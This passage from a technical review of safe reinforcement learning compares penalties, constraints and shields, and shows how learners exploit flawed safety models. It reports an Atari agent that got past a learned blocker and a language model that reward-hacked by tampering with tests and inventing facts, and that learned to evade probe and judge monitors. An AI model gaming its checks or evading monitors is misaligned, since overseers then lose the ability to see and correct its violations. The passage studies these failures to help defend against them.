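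Finding the right λ doesn't identify the right policy, however, because the robot's two routes still tie at 13.3. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another. With most weights, the best policy breaks a requirement, and with the one remaining choice of weights, every policy is equally good. The alternating updates meet the requirements only by switching between policies that each break one, so an engineer can't stop training and assume the latest policy is acceptable. The paper's solution is to give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ after training.

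As Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, guarantees for alternating methods usually apply only to a mixture that stores every policy from training and picks one at random. Any one of those policies may be well over the limit. Lu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the final policy by adding an entropy bonus, the same reward for varied actions that made exact penalties impossible in the previous section. With the bonus, each λ has exactly one best policy. If the robot's bonus has weight 0.5, the best policy at λ = 17 takes the short route on about 10% of trips, with no switching. Their proofs cover problems with a finite table of states and actions, and policies that are simple functions of fixed features, but not deep networks.

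Using a network as the policy creates two further difficulties. Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate every possible policy, but they note that most networks output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a bell curve. A bell curve over steering angles can't represent "left on one trip in ten, otherwise right", and its mean may steer the car between the two roads. Their convergence result also assumes that the learner comes close to the best policy for every λ, and training a network may produce a much worse one.

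They tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. It shrank more slowly with one approximate policy update per round. The agent learned to take the safe bridge with both methods, but it couldn't learn a successful policy when given a very coarse description of its position.

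### Predicted cost or observed cost

The zero duality gap result applies to the cost as written, which may not match the danger the designer cares about. The algorithm uses the cost in two places, the policy update and the multiplier update, and each can use either the learned safety model's predictions or observed violations.

Suppose the safety model scores the short route at 0.10, but the route's true accident rate is 0.30. The limit is still 0.03. The table shows the long-run averages if the robot always responds fully to λ.

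| Policy trained on | λ moved by | λ settles near | Share of short trips | True accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost | Observed cost | 13.3 | 10% | 3% |
| Predicted cost | Observed cost | 40 | 10% | 3% |
| Observed cost | Predicted cost | 13.3 | 30% | 9% |
| Predicted cost | Predicted cost | 40 | 30% | 9% |

The limit applies to whichever signal the algorithm uses to update λ. If it uses observed accidents, λ rises until it makes up for the model's low score. If it uses the model's predictions, it reports an accident rate of 3% while the true rate is 9%. Whether the policy can respond to λ depends on the signal used to train the policy. If the model had scored the short route at 0, a policy trained on predictions would have no reason to avoid that route, and λ would rise indefinitely if the algorithm updated it from observed accidents.

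Low estimates are common in practice. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when both updates depend on the same estimate of cumulative cost, off-policy learners, which reuse data from older policies, underestimate that cost and break the constraint. They account for uncertainty by using a more cautious estimate. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still attributes the poor safety of most off-policy methods to underestimated costs, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) links these underestimates to frequent violations during training, even when a safe optimal policy exists.

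Updating λ using the observed cost gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the safety model. Each update adds at least η(observed cost − d) to λ. Over K updates, the average observed cost can therefore exceed d by at most the total rise in λ divided by ηK. If λ starts at 0 and is 20 after 1,000 updates with η = 1, the average observed cost exceeds d by at most 0.02. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves this kind of bound and notes that it doesn't limit the number of episodes with violations.

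Many current systems train the policy on a cost critic and adjust λ according to the observed cost, so the policy still depends on the critic being roughly right. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports one such baseline in which the critic's estimate fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The policy was trained to minimize that estimate, and its return collapsed. Preventing the estimate from going below zero fixed the problem.

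Observed cost is also noisy when violations are rare. If the robot has accidents on exactly 3% of trips and λ is updated every 20 trips, 54% of the updates will follow a batch with no accidents and will lower λ. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the robot then makes more trips before λ can respond to an accident.

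## What does a shield built on a learned model do to the learner?

A shield stops actions that the safety model scores as too risky, so it can prevent violations from the first step of training. It also changes what the learner experiences, because the action that takes effect may not be the one the learner proposed. A learner trained behind a shield can become reliant on it, and may do worse than one trained without a shield if engineers take the shield away.

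Suppose the delivery robot has a shield with a threshold ε of 0.05. The shield blocks the short route, which scores 0.30, and allows the long route, which scores 0. The robot takes the long route on every trip, for a return of 6 and no accidents. With a penalty of 20, it had about three accidents before it switched to the long route. Raising the short route's return from 10 to 13 makes no difference, because the shield uses only the score. The robot earns less than the 6.4 it could get under a 3% limit on expected cost, because the shield applies ε to each action separately, so safe trips can't offset a risky one.

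### Five ways to override an action

The five common forms of shield differ in what they do with a risky proposal before it takes effect.

Action masking sets the probability of blocked actions to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, an action that passes gets the new probability

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s)

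where the sum covers every action b with q(s,b) ≤ ε. The program has to score all the actions at every step, which is practical when there are only a few, such as the moves in a grid. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a learner with value estimates must also leave out blocked actions when it looks up the best action in the next state. Otherwise it counts on returns that the shield won't let it collect.

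Resampling draws actions from the policy until one passes the shield. This gives each action the same probability as masking does, but the program scores only the actions it draws, so the method also works for continuous actions such as steering angles. It becomes slow when few actions pass. If 1% of draws pass, finding one takes 100 draws on average.

Projection replaces a blocked action with the nearest one that passes. It needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits speeds and angles better than a choice between routes. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple formula that limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times its distance from it. If α is 2 per second and the obstacle is half a metre away, the limit is 1 metre per second. Projection then reduces a proposed approach speed of 3 metres per second to 1 and leaves any sideways speed unchanged.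 A neural network provides no such formula, so the filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which uses a learned critic, searches for the nearest passing action with a fixed number of small adjustments.

Projection maps many different proposed actions to the same action, which can weaken the training signal. Krasowski and colleagues note that it also makes the agent try actions on the edge of the permitted set far more often than those inside it. When the safety model is learned, a small scoring error at that edge is enough to let an unsafe action through.

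Reweighting has no threshold. It multiplies each action's probability by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales:

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · (1 − q(s,a)) / Σ π(b|s) · (1 − q(s,b))

The sum here covers all actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) proved that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, as measured by the safety model. But the shield rules out an action completely only if its score is 1. They therefore add a training term that penalises the policy for a low overall probability of acting safely.

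The last form is a recovery policy. The proposed action goes ahead if q(s,a) ≤ ε. Otherwise, a second policy picks the action. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues train this second policy to minimize the safety critic's score.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose the delivery robot's policy currently proposes the short route 90% of the time and the long route 10% of the time, and the recovery policy keeps the robot at the depot, which gives a return of 0.

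| Shield | Short | Long | Depot | Accident rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 0% | 27% | 9.6 |
| Masking or resampling | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| Reweighting | 86% | 14% | 0% | 26% | 9.5 |
| Recovery policy | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.6 |

Reweighting changes little because the short route is still safe 70% of the time. The recovery policy prevents every accident, but the robot delivers almost nothing until its own policy learns to propose the long route.

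### When no action passes

If every action scores above ε, masking divides by zero, resampling never ends and projection has no solution, so all three need a fallback. *Turning Safety into Competence* switches to a learned fallback policy. Krasowski and colleagues describe controllers that plan several steps ahead and keep following the previous plan if they can't find a new safe one.

Reweighting still gives action probabilities, but they can make an action look better than it is. If two equally likely actions score 0.98 and 0.99, their new probabilities are two thirds and one third, although both are almost certain to end badly. A recovery policy doesn't need any action to pass, and it acts even when its own choice scores above ε.

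Shields with a proof avoid leaving the agent without a permitted action by accepting an action only if every state it could lead to also has an acceptable action. A learned critic comes with no such guarantee, and a few false positives can block every action.

### The shield becomes part of the environment

Let P(s′|s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. With a recovery policy in place, the learner that proposes a experiences these transitions instead:

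- P(s′|s,a) if q(s,a) ≤ ε
- P(s′|s,a_rec) if q(s,a) > ε, where a_rec is the recovery policy's action

When the delivery robot proposes the short route, it now ends up back at the depot. The reward changes too, because it depends on the action that takes effect.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) treats the environment and the shield together as a new decision problem. It proves that if the shield is perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable and no others, the best policy for the new problem earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. Any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary problems of this kind also finds it here, and it needs no information about the shield.

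The proof also requires the shield to stay the same throughout training. A safety critic that keeps learning breaks this condition, because an action it allowed earlier may later trigger the recovery policy. One remedy is to train the critic beforehand and then freeze it. In 2020 experiments with a simulated arm that had to extract a block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that skipping this pretraining did much more harm than skipping the updates during the task.

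The altered transitions can make learning faster. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Elnagdi (2026) trained three simulated robots to move in formation. Their shield used a known model of their motion to plan around collisions. The robots brought their average formation error below half a metre within 1,000 episodes, compared with about 4,000 without the shield. A collision ended the episode, so unshielded robots lost much of their practice time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a task in which an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The agent learned quickly with a mask calculated before training, but without the mask it never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

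### Learning from the proposed action or the executed one

When a shield replaces an action, the training program can record either the action the learner proposed or the one executed in its place. Recording the executed action can leave the learner stuck, even though that action caused the outcome.

Suppose the robot values the short route at 10 and the long route at 6, and the recovery policy again keeps it at the depot.

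1. The robot proposes the short route because 10 is more than 6.
2. The shield blocks the proposal, and the robot stays at the depot for a return of 0.
3. If the program records the executed action, it learns that staying at the depot is worth 0. The estimate for the short route remains at 10.
4. On the next trip, the robot proposes the short route again.

Apart from occasional random exploration, this repeats forever. The value of 10 is correct for taking the short route but not for proposing it.

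Recovery RL relabels the transition by recording the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, as though proposing the short route had led to a return of 0. If each update moves the short route's estimated return a tenth of the way to 0, five blocked trips lower it from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9. The robot then proposes the long route, without having had an accident.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the safety critic and the recovery policy on a second record, which contains the executed action. These two have to learn what executed actions do, while the task policy has to learn what happens after it proposes an action. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded at the block task.

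Relabelling is not the best choice for every shield. In 2022 Krasowski and colleagues compared four kinds of record on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Two kinds did clearly better or worse depending on the form of shield:

- Recording the proposed action alone worked much less well with projection than with replacement by a random safe action.
- Recording the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement.

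The best results for both shields came from recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened. With masking of discrete actions, there is no question of which action to record, because the policy can pick only permitted ones.

Elnagdi's more recent system also records the proposed action and penalises the distance between it and the executed one. It includes the executed action in the learner's next observation. The penalty shrank during training, so the robots' proposals moved closer to what the shield would allow.

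Policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probabilities of actions that led to high returns, have a related problem. Suppose all rewards are negative, the long route returns −6, and a mask blocks the short route, so the robot always takes the long one. A simple update then lowers the long route's probability in the original policy because its return was negative, which raises the probability of the blocked route. Yang, Marra and colleagues instead calculate the update from the shielded probabilities. The long route already has a shielded probability of 1, so the update changes nothing. They proved that their method finds an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. The method needs a differentiable formula for the shielded probabilities, which reweighting provides and resampling does not.

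### Looking one step ahead or many

A one-step shield checks only whether the next state is unsafe, so it can react too late, as a classifier of the present state can. On the ramp from the first section, it would let the robot roll off the top, and after that, blocking actions would no longer help.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the reweighting shield to options, which are longer stretches of behaviour. In the paper's simulated city, each option is to drive in one direction until the next junction. An option's safety score is the probability that every step is safe. An option with three steps, each safe with probability 0.9 independently of the others, scores 0.9³, or about 0.73.

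The agent learns this probability from one-step scores by a recursion:

P(safe|s,o) = E[P(safe|s,a) · (τ + (1 − τ) · P(safe|s′,o))]

Here o is the option, a is its action in state s, and τ is the probability that the option ends in the next state, s′. If the option ends there, only the safety of the current step counts. Otherwise, that is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps. Unlike the safety critic's recursion, this one doesn't discount distant dangers or assume that a violation ends the episode. The scores also don't depend on which options the agent will choose later, so they don't go out of date as those choices change.

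On one map, the car repeated its previous move 30% of the time whatever the agent chose, so braking next to a pedestrian could fail. The option shield cut violations by 98% compared with the one-step shield when its critic had trained beforehand, and by 75% when the critic learned during the task. The 75% figure is the better guide where nobody can collect data in advance. The agent with the option shield also chose whole stretches of road rather than single moves, so the shield may not account for the whole reduction. The one-step safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise, which would be hard to arrange on a real street.

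*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) instead weights each action by the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps if a backup policy takes over. An action can then pass even if the learner would handle the next few steps badly, as long as the backup policy would handle them well.

### Proofs from a known model, conditions from a learned one

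If designers know how likely each action is to lead to each state, they can calculate the risk instead of learning it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for problems with a finite number of states:

1. For each state, calculate m(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve. It is 1 for unsafe states. For the others, it is the smallest value, over all actions, of the average m(s′) in the next state.
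2. Raise these values slightly if necessary, so that calculation errors can't make a state look safer than it is.
3. Give the agent a risk allowance, which starts at p, the highest probability of a violation that the designer accepts.
4. At each step, let the agent choose a mix of actions and an allowance for each possible next state. The average of the new allowances can't exceed the current one, and no state may get less than its m(s).

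Every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance provably keeps the probability of a violation at or below p, both during and after training. With p = 0.03, the delivery robot can take the short route on one trip in ten and earn 6.4, the same as with constrained optimization. However, the shield enforces the limit from the first trip, while constrained optimization does so only after λ has settled.

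The guarantee for Recovery RL depends on the critic's scores being correct and the recovery policy reducing the risk. If the critic wrongly gave the short route a score of 0.04, the robot could take it every time and have an accident on 30% of trips. The recovery policy can also fail. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, it was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the risk but the recovery policy had either failed to reduce it or taken over too late.

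Oh and colleagues tested how much a check against a simulator adds. They trained a fallback policy and a safety score for a simulated car, then built two shields from them. One relied on the learned score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. The simulation-based shield had no violations in two tasks with five runs each. The score-based shield had some, though fewer than two methods without a shield. Simulation makes errors in the learned parts much less dangerous because a poor fallback policy leads to more blocked actions rather than more crashes, but the simulator must be accurate enough to trust at every step.

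### Taking the shield away after training

A shield adds computation to every decision, and Yang, Werner and colleagues point out that noisy sensors can make it unreliable on a real robot. Engineers may therefore want to train with a shield and run the finished policy without it.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares agents trained with and without a shield in a game where snakes try to cut each other off. After 270,000 training episodes, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without one outperformed every agent trained with one, even when blocked actions had carried a penalty of 100. A possible reason is that this penalty applied to actions that might lead to a violation later, while the unshielded agent learned from actions that caused one immediately.

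Yang, Werner and colleagues got a better result in 2025 by adding a penalty to the reward. The penalty grew with the size of the shield's correction. They tested a simulated robot in 1,000 random layouts, counting a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with the shield on | Success with the shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
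| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the shield was removed, the agent trained with only a shield did worse than the agent that had never had one. With the shield on, a robot can head straight for an obstacle without hitting it, so it never receives the penalty for a collision. The table also suggests that the policy learned most of its caution from the graded penalty rather than the shield, since adding the shield to the penalty gained less than one percentage point. The gap was wider when random disturbances affected the robot's movement, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

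Elnagdi's formation robots, which were also penalized for corrections, performed almost as well without the shield. Removing it raised collisions from 0 to 1.4% over 1,000 trials without obstacles, and from 0 to 2.5% with obstacles. The success rate with obstacles hardly changed, from 96.2% to 96.0%, because fewer runs timed out. Both this shield and the one in *CBF-RL* used known models or distances, so the results show the effect of relying on a shield without the errors a learned critic would add.

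Removing the shield gradually may also help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents relied too much on a shield that was switched off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent experiences the consequences of some forbidden actions while still learning.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) does the reverse and phases the shield in. In one environment, the shield was active in every other episode after episode 20 and in all of them after episode 30. At test time, the agent had a seventh as many violations as an unshielded agent. Starting late lets a learned safety model train on some failures before it begins to prevent them, but the agent has to cause those failures.

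Another option is to leave the shield on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in both phases, so the policy can learn strategies that rarely trigger it. The optimality proof by Oh and colleagues covers only this case, because the policy it describes is optimal for an environment that includes the shield.

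## Which method lets the learner exploit the safety model's mistakes?

All three do. If the safety model scores a dangerous, high-reward action as safe, the learner can be led to that action under a penalty, a constraint on the model's scores or a shield. The learner exploits the safety model when it gains reward through these false negatives. The methods differ in how strongly they push the learner towards such errors and in whether the designer's measurements reveal the violations.

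### A third route

Suppose the delivery robot discovers an alley. It is the most dangerous of the three routes, but the safety model has no training data from similar places and gives the alley a score of 0.

| Route | Return | Accident risk | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Alley | 9 | 0.40 | 0 |

A robot without a safety model ignores the alley, because the short route returns more.

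With a reward penalty, the short route returns 10 − 0.30λ and the alley returns 9 for any λ. The learner prefers the alley once λ exceeds 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Raising λ further doesn't change its choice, because the long route never returns more than 6.

The alley has a predicted cost of zero, so under a 3% limit on predicted cost, the robot takes the short route on 10% of trips and the alley on the other 90%. The predicted cost is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, exactly at the limit, but the true accident rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.39.

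A shield with ε = 0.05 blocks the short route and lets the other two through, and the robot picks the alley.

| Method | Routes taken | Return | Predicted accident rate | True accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety model | Short | 10 | – | 30% |
| Penalty, λ = 20 | Alley | 9 | 0% | 40% |
| Constraint, limit 3% | 10% short, 90% alley | 9.1 | 3% | 39% |
| Shield, ε = 0.05 | Alley | 9 | 0% | 40% |

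Each method leaves the robot with more accidents than it had without a safety model, and with a lower return.

A learner that trains on observed accidents has no score to exploit. For that learner the alley is worth 9 − 0.40λ, which is below the short route's 10 − 0.30λ at every λ, so it never settles on the alley, but it has to have accidents to learn this.

### How hard each method pushes

Under a penalty or a constraint, the learner gains from any fall in the score, even if the danger doesn't fall. At λ = 20, switching to an action that scores 0.1 lower is worth 2 points of return. A shield offers no such gain. Actions that score 0.04 and 0 both pass, and the learner chooses between them on reward alone.

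In the table above, the alley's return was high enough to attract the robot under every method. Suppose instead that the alley returns only 5, and the safety model wrongly gives the long route a score of 0.04. With the shield, the robot takes the long route, because the shield allows both routes and the long route's return of 6 is higher. With a penalty of λ = 30, the long route is worth only 4.8, so the robot takes the alley. With the 3% limit on predicted cost, taking the long route every time would exceed the limit, so the robot takes the alley on a quarter of its trips and has an accident on 10% of all trips. The penalty and the constraint both push the robot toward the alley, where the safety model underestimates the danger, even though the task reward favors the long route.

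Many shields also penalize the learner when they intervene. This again gives the learner an incentive to find actions the safety model doesn't flag, although the incentive ends once the score is below ε.

The designer may not notice any of this from the logs. With the original alley, the penalised robot has an average score of 0 and a healthy return, and the constrained robot's cost is exactly at the limit. The shield's interventions fall to zero, as they would if the robot had learned to be careful. The designer could detect the problem only with a separate count of real accidents.

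### When real accidents raise λ and nothing changes

One fix is to adjust λ based on observed accidents while still training the policy on the model's scores. Raising λ can make up for a score that is too low, but not for a score of 0, because λ multiplies the score.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives a minimal counterexample. An agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on cost is 0. The unsafe event was missing from the safety model's training data, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

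1. The policy compares 0 − λ × 0 with 1 − λ × 0 and picks the unsafe action.
2. The program observes a cost of 1, which is over the limit, and raises λ by one step.
3. The policy makes the same comparison, with the same result.

λ grows without bound and the policy stays unsafe.

The delivery robot does the same. Once λ passes 3.3, it takes the alley on every trip, and the observed accident rate is 0.37 above the limit. With a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.37 per round, to about 370 after 1,000 rounds, and the alley is still worth 9. The guarantee from the discussion of constraints, that the average excess cost is at most the total rise in λ divided by the number of rounds, still holds, but it only limits the excess to about 0.37. A λ that keeps climbing while behaviour stays the same is at least a useful warning sign, which would not appear if λ were updated using predicted cost.

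Tightening a shield has the same problem. The alley and the long route both score 0, and no threshold can separate two actions with the same score. Accidents can help here only if they are used to change the safety model.

Safety models more often underestimate a danger than miss it completely. The same paper trains teams of agents inside a learned simulator that also predicts cost. In 17 of 18 runs, the simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred. Its prediction was 33% too low in one simulated battle and 35% too low for one running robot. If every score in the delivery example were a third too low, a 3% limit on predicted cost would allow a true accident rate of 4.5%.

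Updating λ from observed cost can correct for predictions that are uniformly too low. In the battle, where the cost limit was 0, λ had reached 0.54 after 100,000 interactions when updated from observed cost, and the average cost was 2.05. When updated from predicted cost, λ had reached 0.22 and the average cost was 2.49. The share of battles won was the same. With three runs each and standard deviations of about 0.4, the difference in cost could be due to chance. With λ fixed at 0, the cost was 5.28, so the simulator's predictions were useful even though they were too low.

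### Blocking and penalising in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, compared a learned shield with a penalty, and one of their agents found a way past the shield. They chose a catastrophe for each of three video games:

- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
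- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting false positives to avoid false negatives. The blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

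The comparison agent had the same start, but afterwards it received the penalty without any blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. In Space Invaders, the learning program limited every reward to plus or minus 1, so the penalty could not outweigh a whole game's rewards. Since the blocked agent also received penalties, the experiment measures what blocking adds to a penalty.

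Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalised agents caused far fewer but never stopped causing them. The blocked agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and learned faster and scored higher than the penalised ones. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths from 5,000 to 100 per million frames.

### The Pong agent forgot

Exploitation doesn't explain why the penalty failed in Pong. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after training. They separately switched off two possible causes of these attempts, the randomness in the agent's choices and further learning.

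| How the agent chose | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued increased the attempts at catastrophic actions, so randomness was not the cause. Only stopping the learning reduced them. The policy's probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered the game, which is the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. With a penalty, the agent must go through another catastrophe to relearn what to avoid, whereas a blocker stops the attempt.

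The researchers found no false negatives in the Pong blocker. It even stopped an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The zone was a simple strip of the screen, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for the blocker to learn it.

### The Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment on the first level can replay part of it and collect more points than it would on the second level, so the agent had a reason to look for errors in the blocker. The blocker detected the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. Deaths spiked briefly a few times, but the agent's score fell during those spikes, so they were due to blocker errors rather than exploitation.

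After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight, and this time the score rose too. The agent had found a way of dying that didn't resemble the blocker's training examples. It had tried many behaviors, and the reward reinforced the one the blocker failed to stop, even though the agent was not trained to deceive the blocker.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After they retrained the blocker, the average death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames. They found the problem because the game counts deaths. If they had relied on the blocker's decisions, the agent would have seemed safe, because the blocker rarely stopped it.

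### Training a language model against a monitor

More recent work shows how the method of applying a safety model changes the pressure on the learner. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, the model could tamper with the tests that graded its program. In a medical chat, it could get partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and in a biography task, it could increase its reward by inventing facts. Using such loopholes, known as reward hacking, counts as the violation here.

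Each set-up was run with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. Most of the experiments used the coding task, where a run lasted 400 steps and each step used 16 answers to each of 16 problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests.

The safety model, or monitor, was either a probe or a judge. A probe is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity, and a judge is a larger language model that reads the answer. In the basic set-up, an answer lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it.

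All ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking, and so did most runs with the penalty. The model trained against the probe first exploited errors the probe already had. Later its internal activity also shifted, so the probe missed hacks it would have caught before. When the model was trained against the judge, its answers changed in ways that made the judge more likely to misread them.

Checking the answers with a second judge was of limited help. Training cut the accuracy of the judge it used by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A designer who checks a learner with a second, similar safety model may therefore miss the same violations.

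### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

Wong and colleagues compared the penalty with a gentler method that drops flagged answers from training, so they count neither for nor against the behaviour in them. Like a shield, this method gives the learner no direct reward for avoiding the monitor, but it can't prevent a flagged answer because the learner has already produced it.

With probes, dropping completely stopped the shift in internal activity. But hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning still earned full reward, and some runs learned them. With judges, dropping had no advantage over the penalty.

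Dropping hacks from training can fail even with perfect labels. When the researchers removed every true hack, the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. Failed attempts at tampering did not count as hacks, and neither did correct programs that also tampered with the tests. Both stayed in the training data, and training reinforced them because nothing marked tampering itself as bad. Similarly, if the delivery company deleted every trip that ended in an accident, the robot would learn from the remaining trips that the short route returns 10.

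The strength of the penalty also mattered. The researchers measured it as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking began. Stronger penalties were associated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also with somewhat more evasion of the probe (a much weaker correlation, 0.24 in magnitude). Light penalties didn't stop hacking at all, because hacking still increased the total reward after the deduction. At the other extreme, the penalty rose with the probe's score to a maximum of twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced worthless answers that the probe did not flag.

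Exploitation also depends on how much reward the learner can get without it. When the researchers replaced hard problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. In the delivery example, the learner would no longer prefer the alley if the long route's return were above 9, even with the same safety model.

They then combined several of these lessons on the other two tasks. They used a lower threshold and easier problems, along with either a more capable judge or, for the probe, dropping instead of a penalty. In the biography task, the basic judge had made no difference, but the improved judge set-up stopped the hack. The improved probe barely helped there, because it recognised only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

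### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

The judge had been 86% accurate in tests before training. To find out how much accuracy matters by itself, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These monitors, at 90% and even 70% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate.

A successful hack earns 3.5 points. If a monitor catches a random 90% of hacks, the average penalty is 2.7, which leaves 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns 1.55 on average, or 1.25 after false alarms, so honest work earns more. If another monitor also catches 90% of the hacks in a test set but always misses one type, hacks of that type still earn the full 3.5 points, and the learner will find them in training. Random errors can also make hacking the better choice. At 70% accuracy, hacking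 earns 1.4 on average and honest work earns 0.65.

The harm from the safety model's mistakes depends on the method. Suppose the delivery robot's safety model gives the alley its correct score of 0.40 on a random half of trips and 0 on the rest.

| Method | True accident rate if the alley always scores 0 | True accident rate if it scores 0 on a random half of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 20 | 40% | 0% |
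| Constraint, limit 3% | 39% | 6% |
| Shield, ε = 0.05 | 40% | 20% |

The penalty averages out the errors. It takes an average of 20 × 0.20 = 4 points off the alley's return of 9, leaving 5, so the robot takes the long route. Under the constraint, the alley's average score is half its true risk, and the robot takes it on 15% of trips. The shield acts on each score separately. It lets the robot into the alley whenever the score is 0, and the robot keeps trying to enter because it earns 9 each time it gets through. A shield therefore discourages the learner less than a penalty does when the errors are random, but both fail when the safety model consistently misses a danger.

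### Raising the scores of untested actions

The most direct remedy is to make the safety model pessimistic about actions it knows little about. How far it has to raise the alley's score depends on the method:

- Behind the shield, any score above 0.05 is enough.
- With a penalty of 20, the score must exceed 0.15, because 9 − 20 × 0.15 = 6.
- With the limit on predicted cost, the robot gives up the alley only when the score exceeds 0.225. At 0.15 it still takes the alley on 20% of trips and has an accident on 8% of all trips.

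A small correction therefore fixes the shield before the other two methods. It also harms the shield first if it raises the long route's score too, since a score above 0.05 for that route would leave the robot with no permitted route.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a safety critic to overestimate risk selectively. They added a term to the usual squared error, so that training minimises

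½(Q − target)² + α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions)

Here the target is the right-hand side of the safety critic's recursion, and α sets the amount of pessimism. The added term lowers scores for actions in the records and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. The two averages cancel if the policy chooses much the same actions as before, but the score rises if it starts to favour something the records hardly contain, such as the alley. Once there are enough recorded trips through the alley, the correction fades and the score depends on the accidents on those trips.

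The critic then feeds both a shield and a constraint with a self-adjusting λ. The shield draws up to 100 actions from the policy and uses the threshold

ε = (1 − γ)(d − f)

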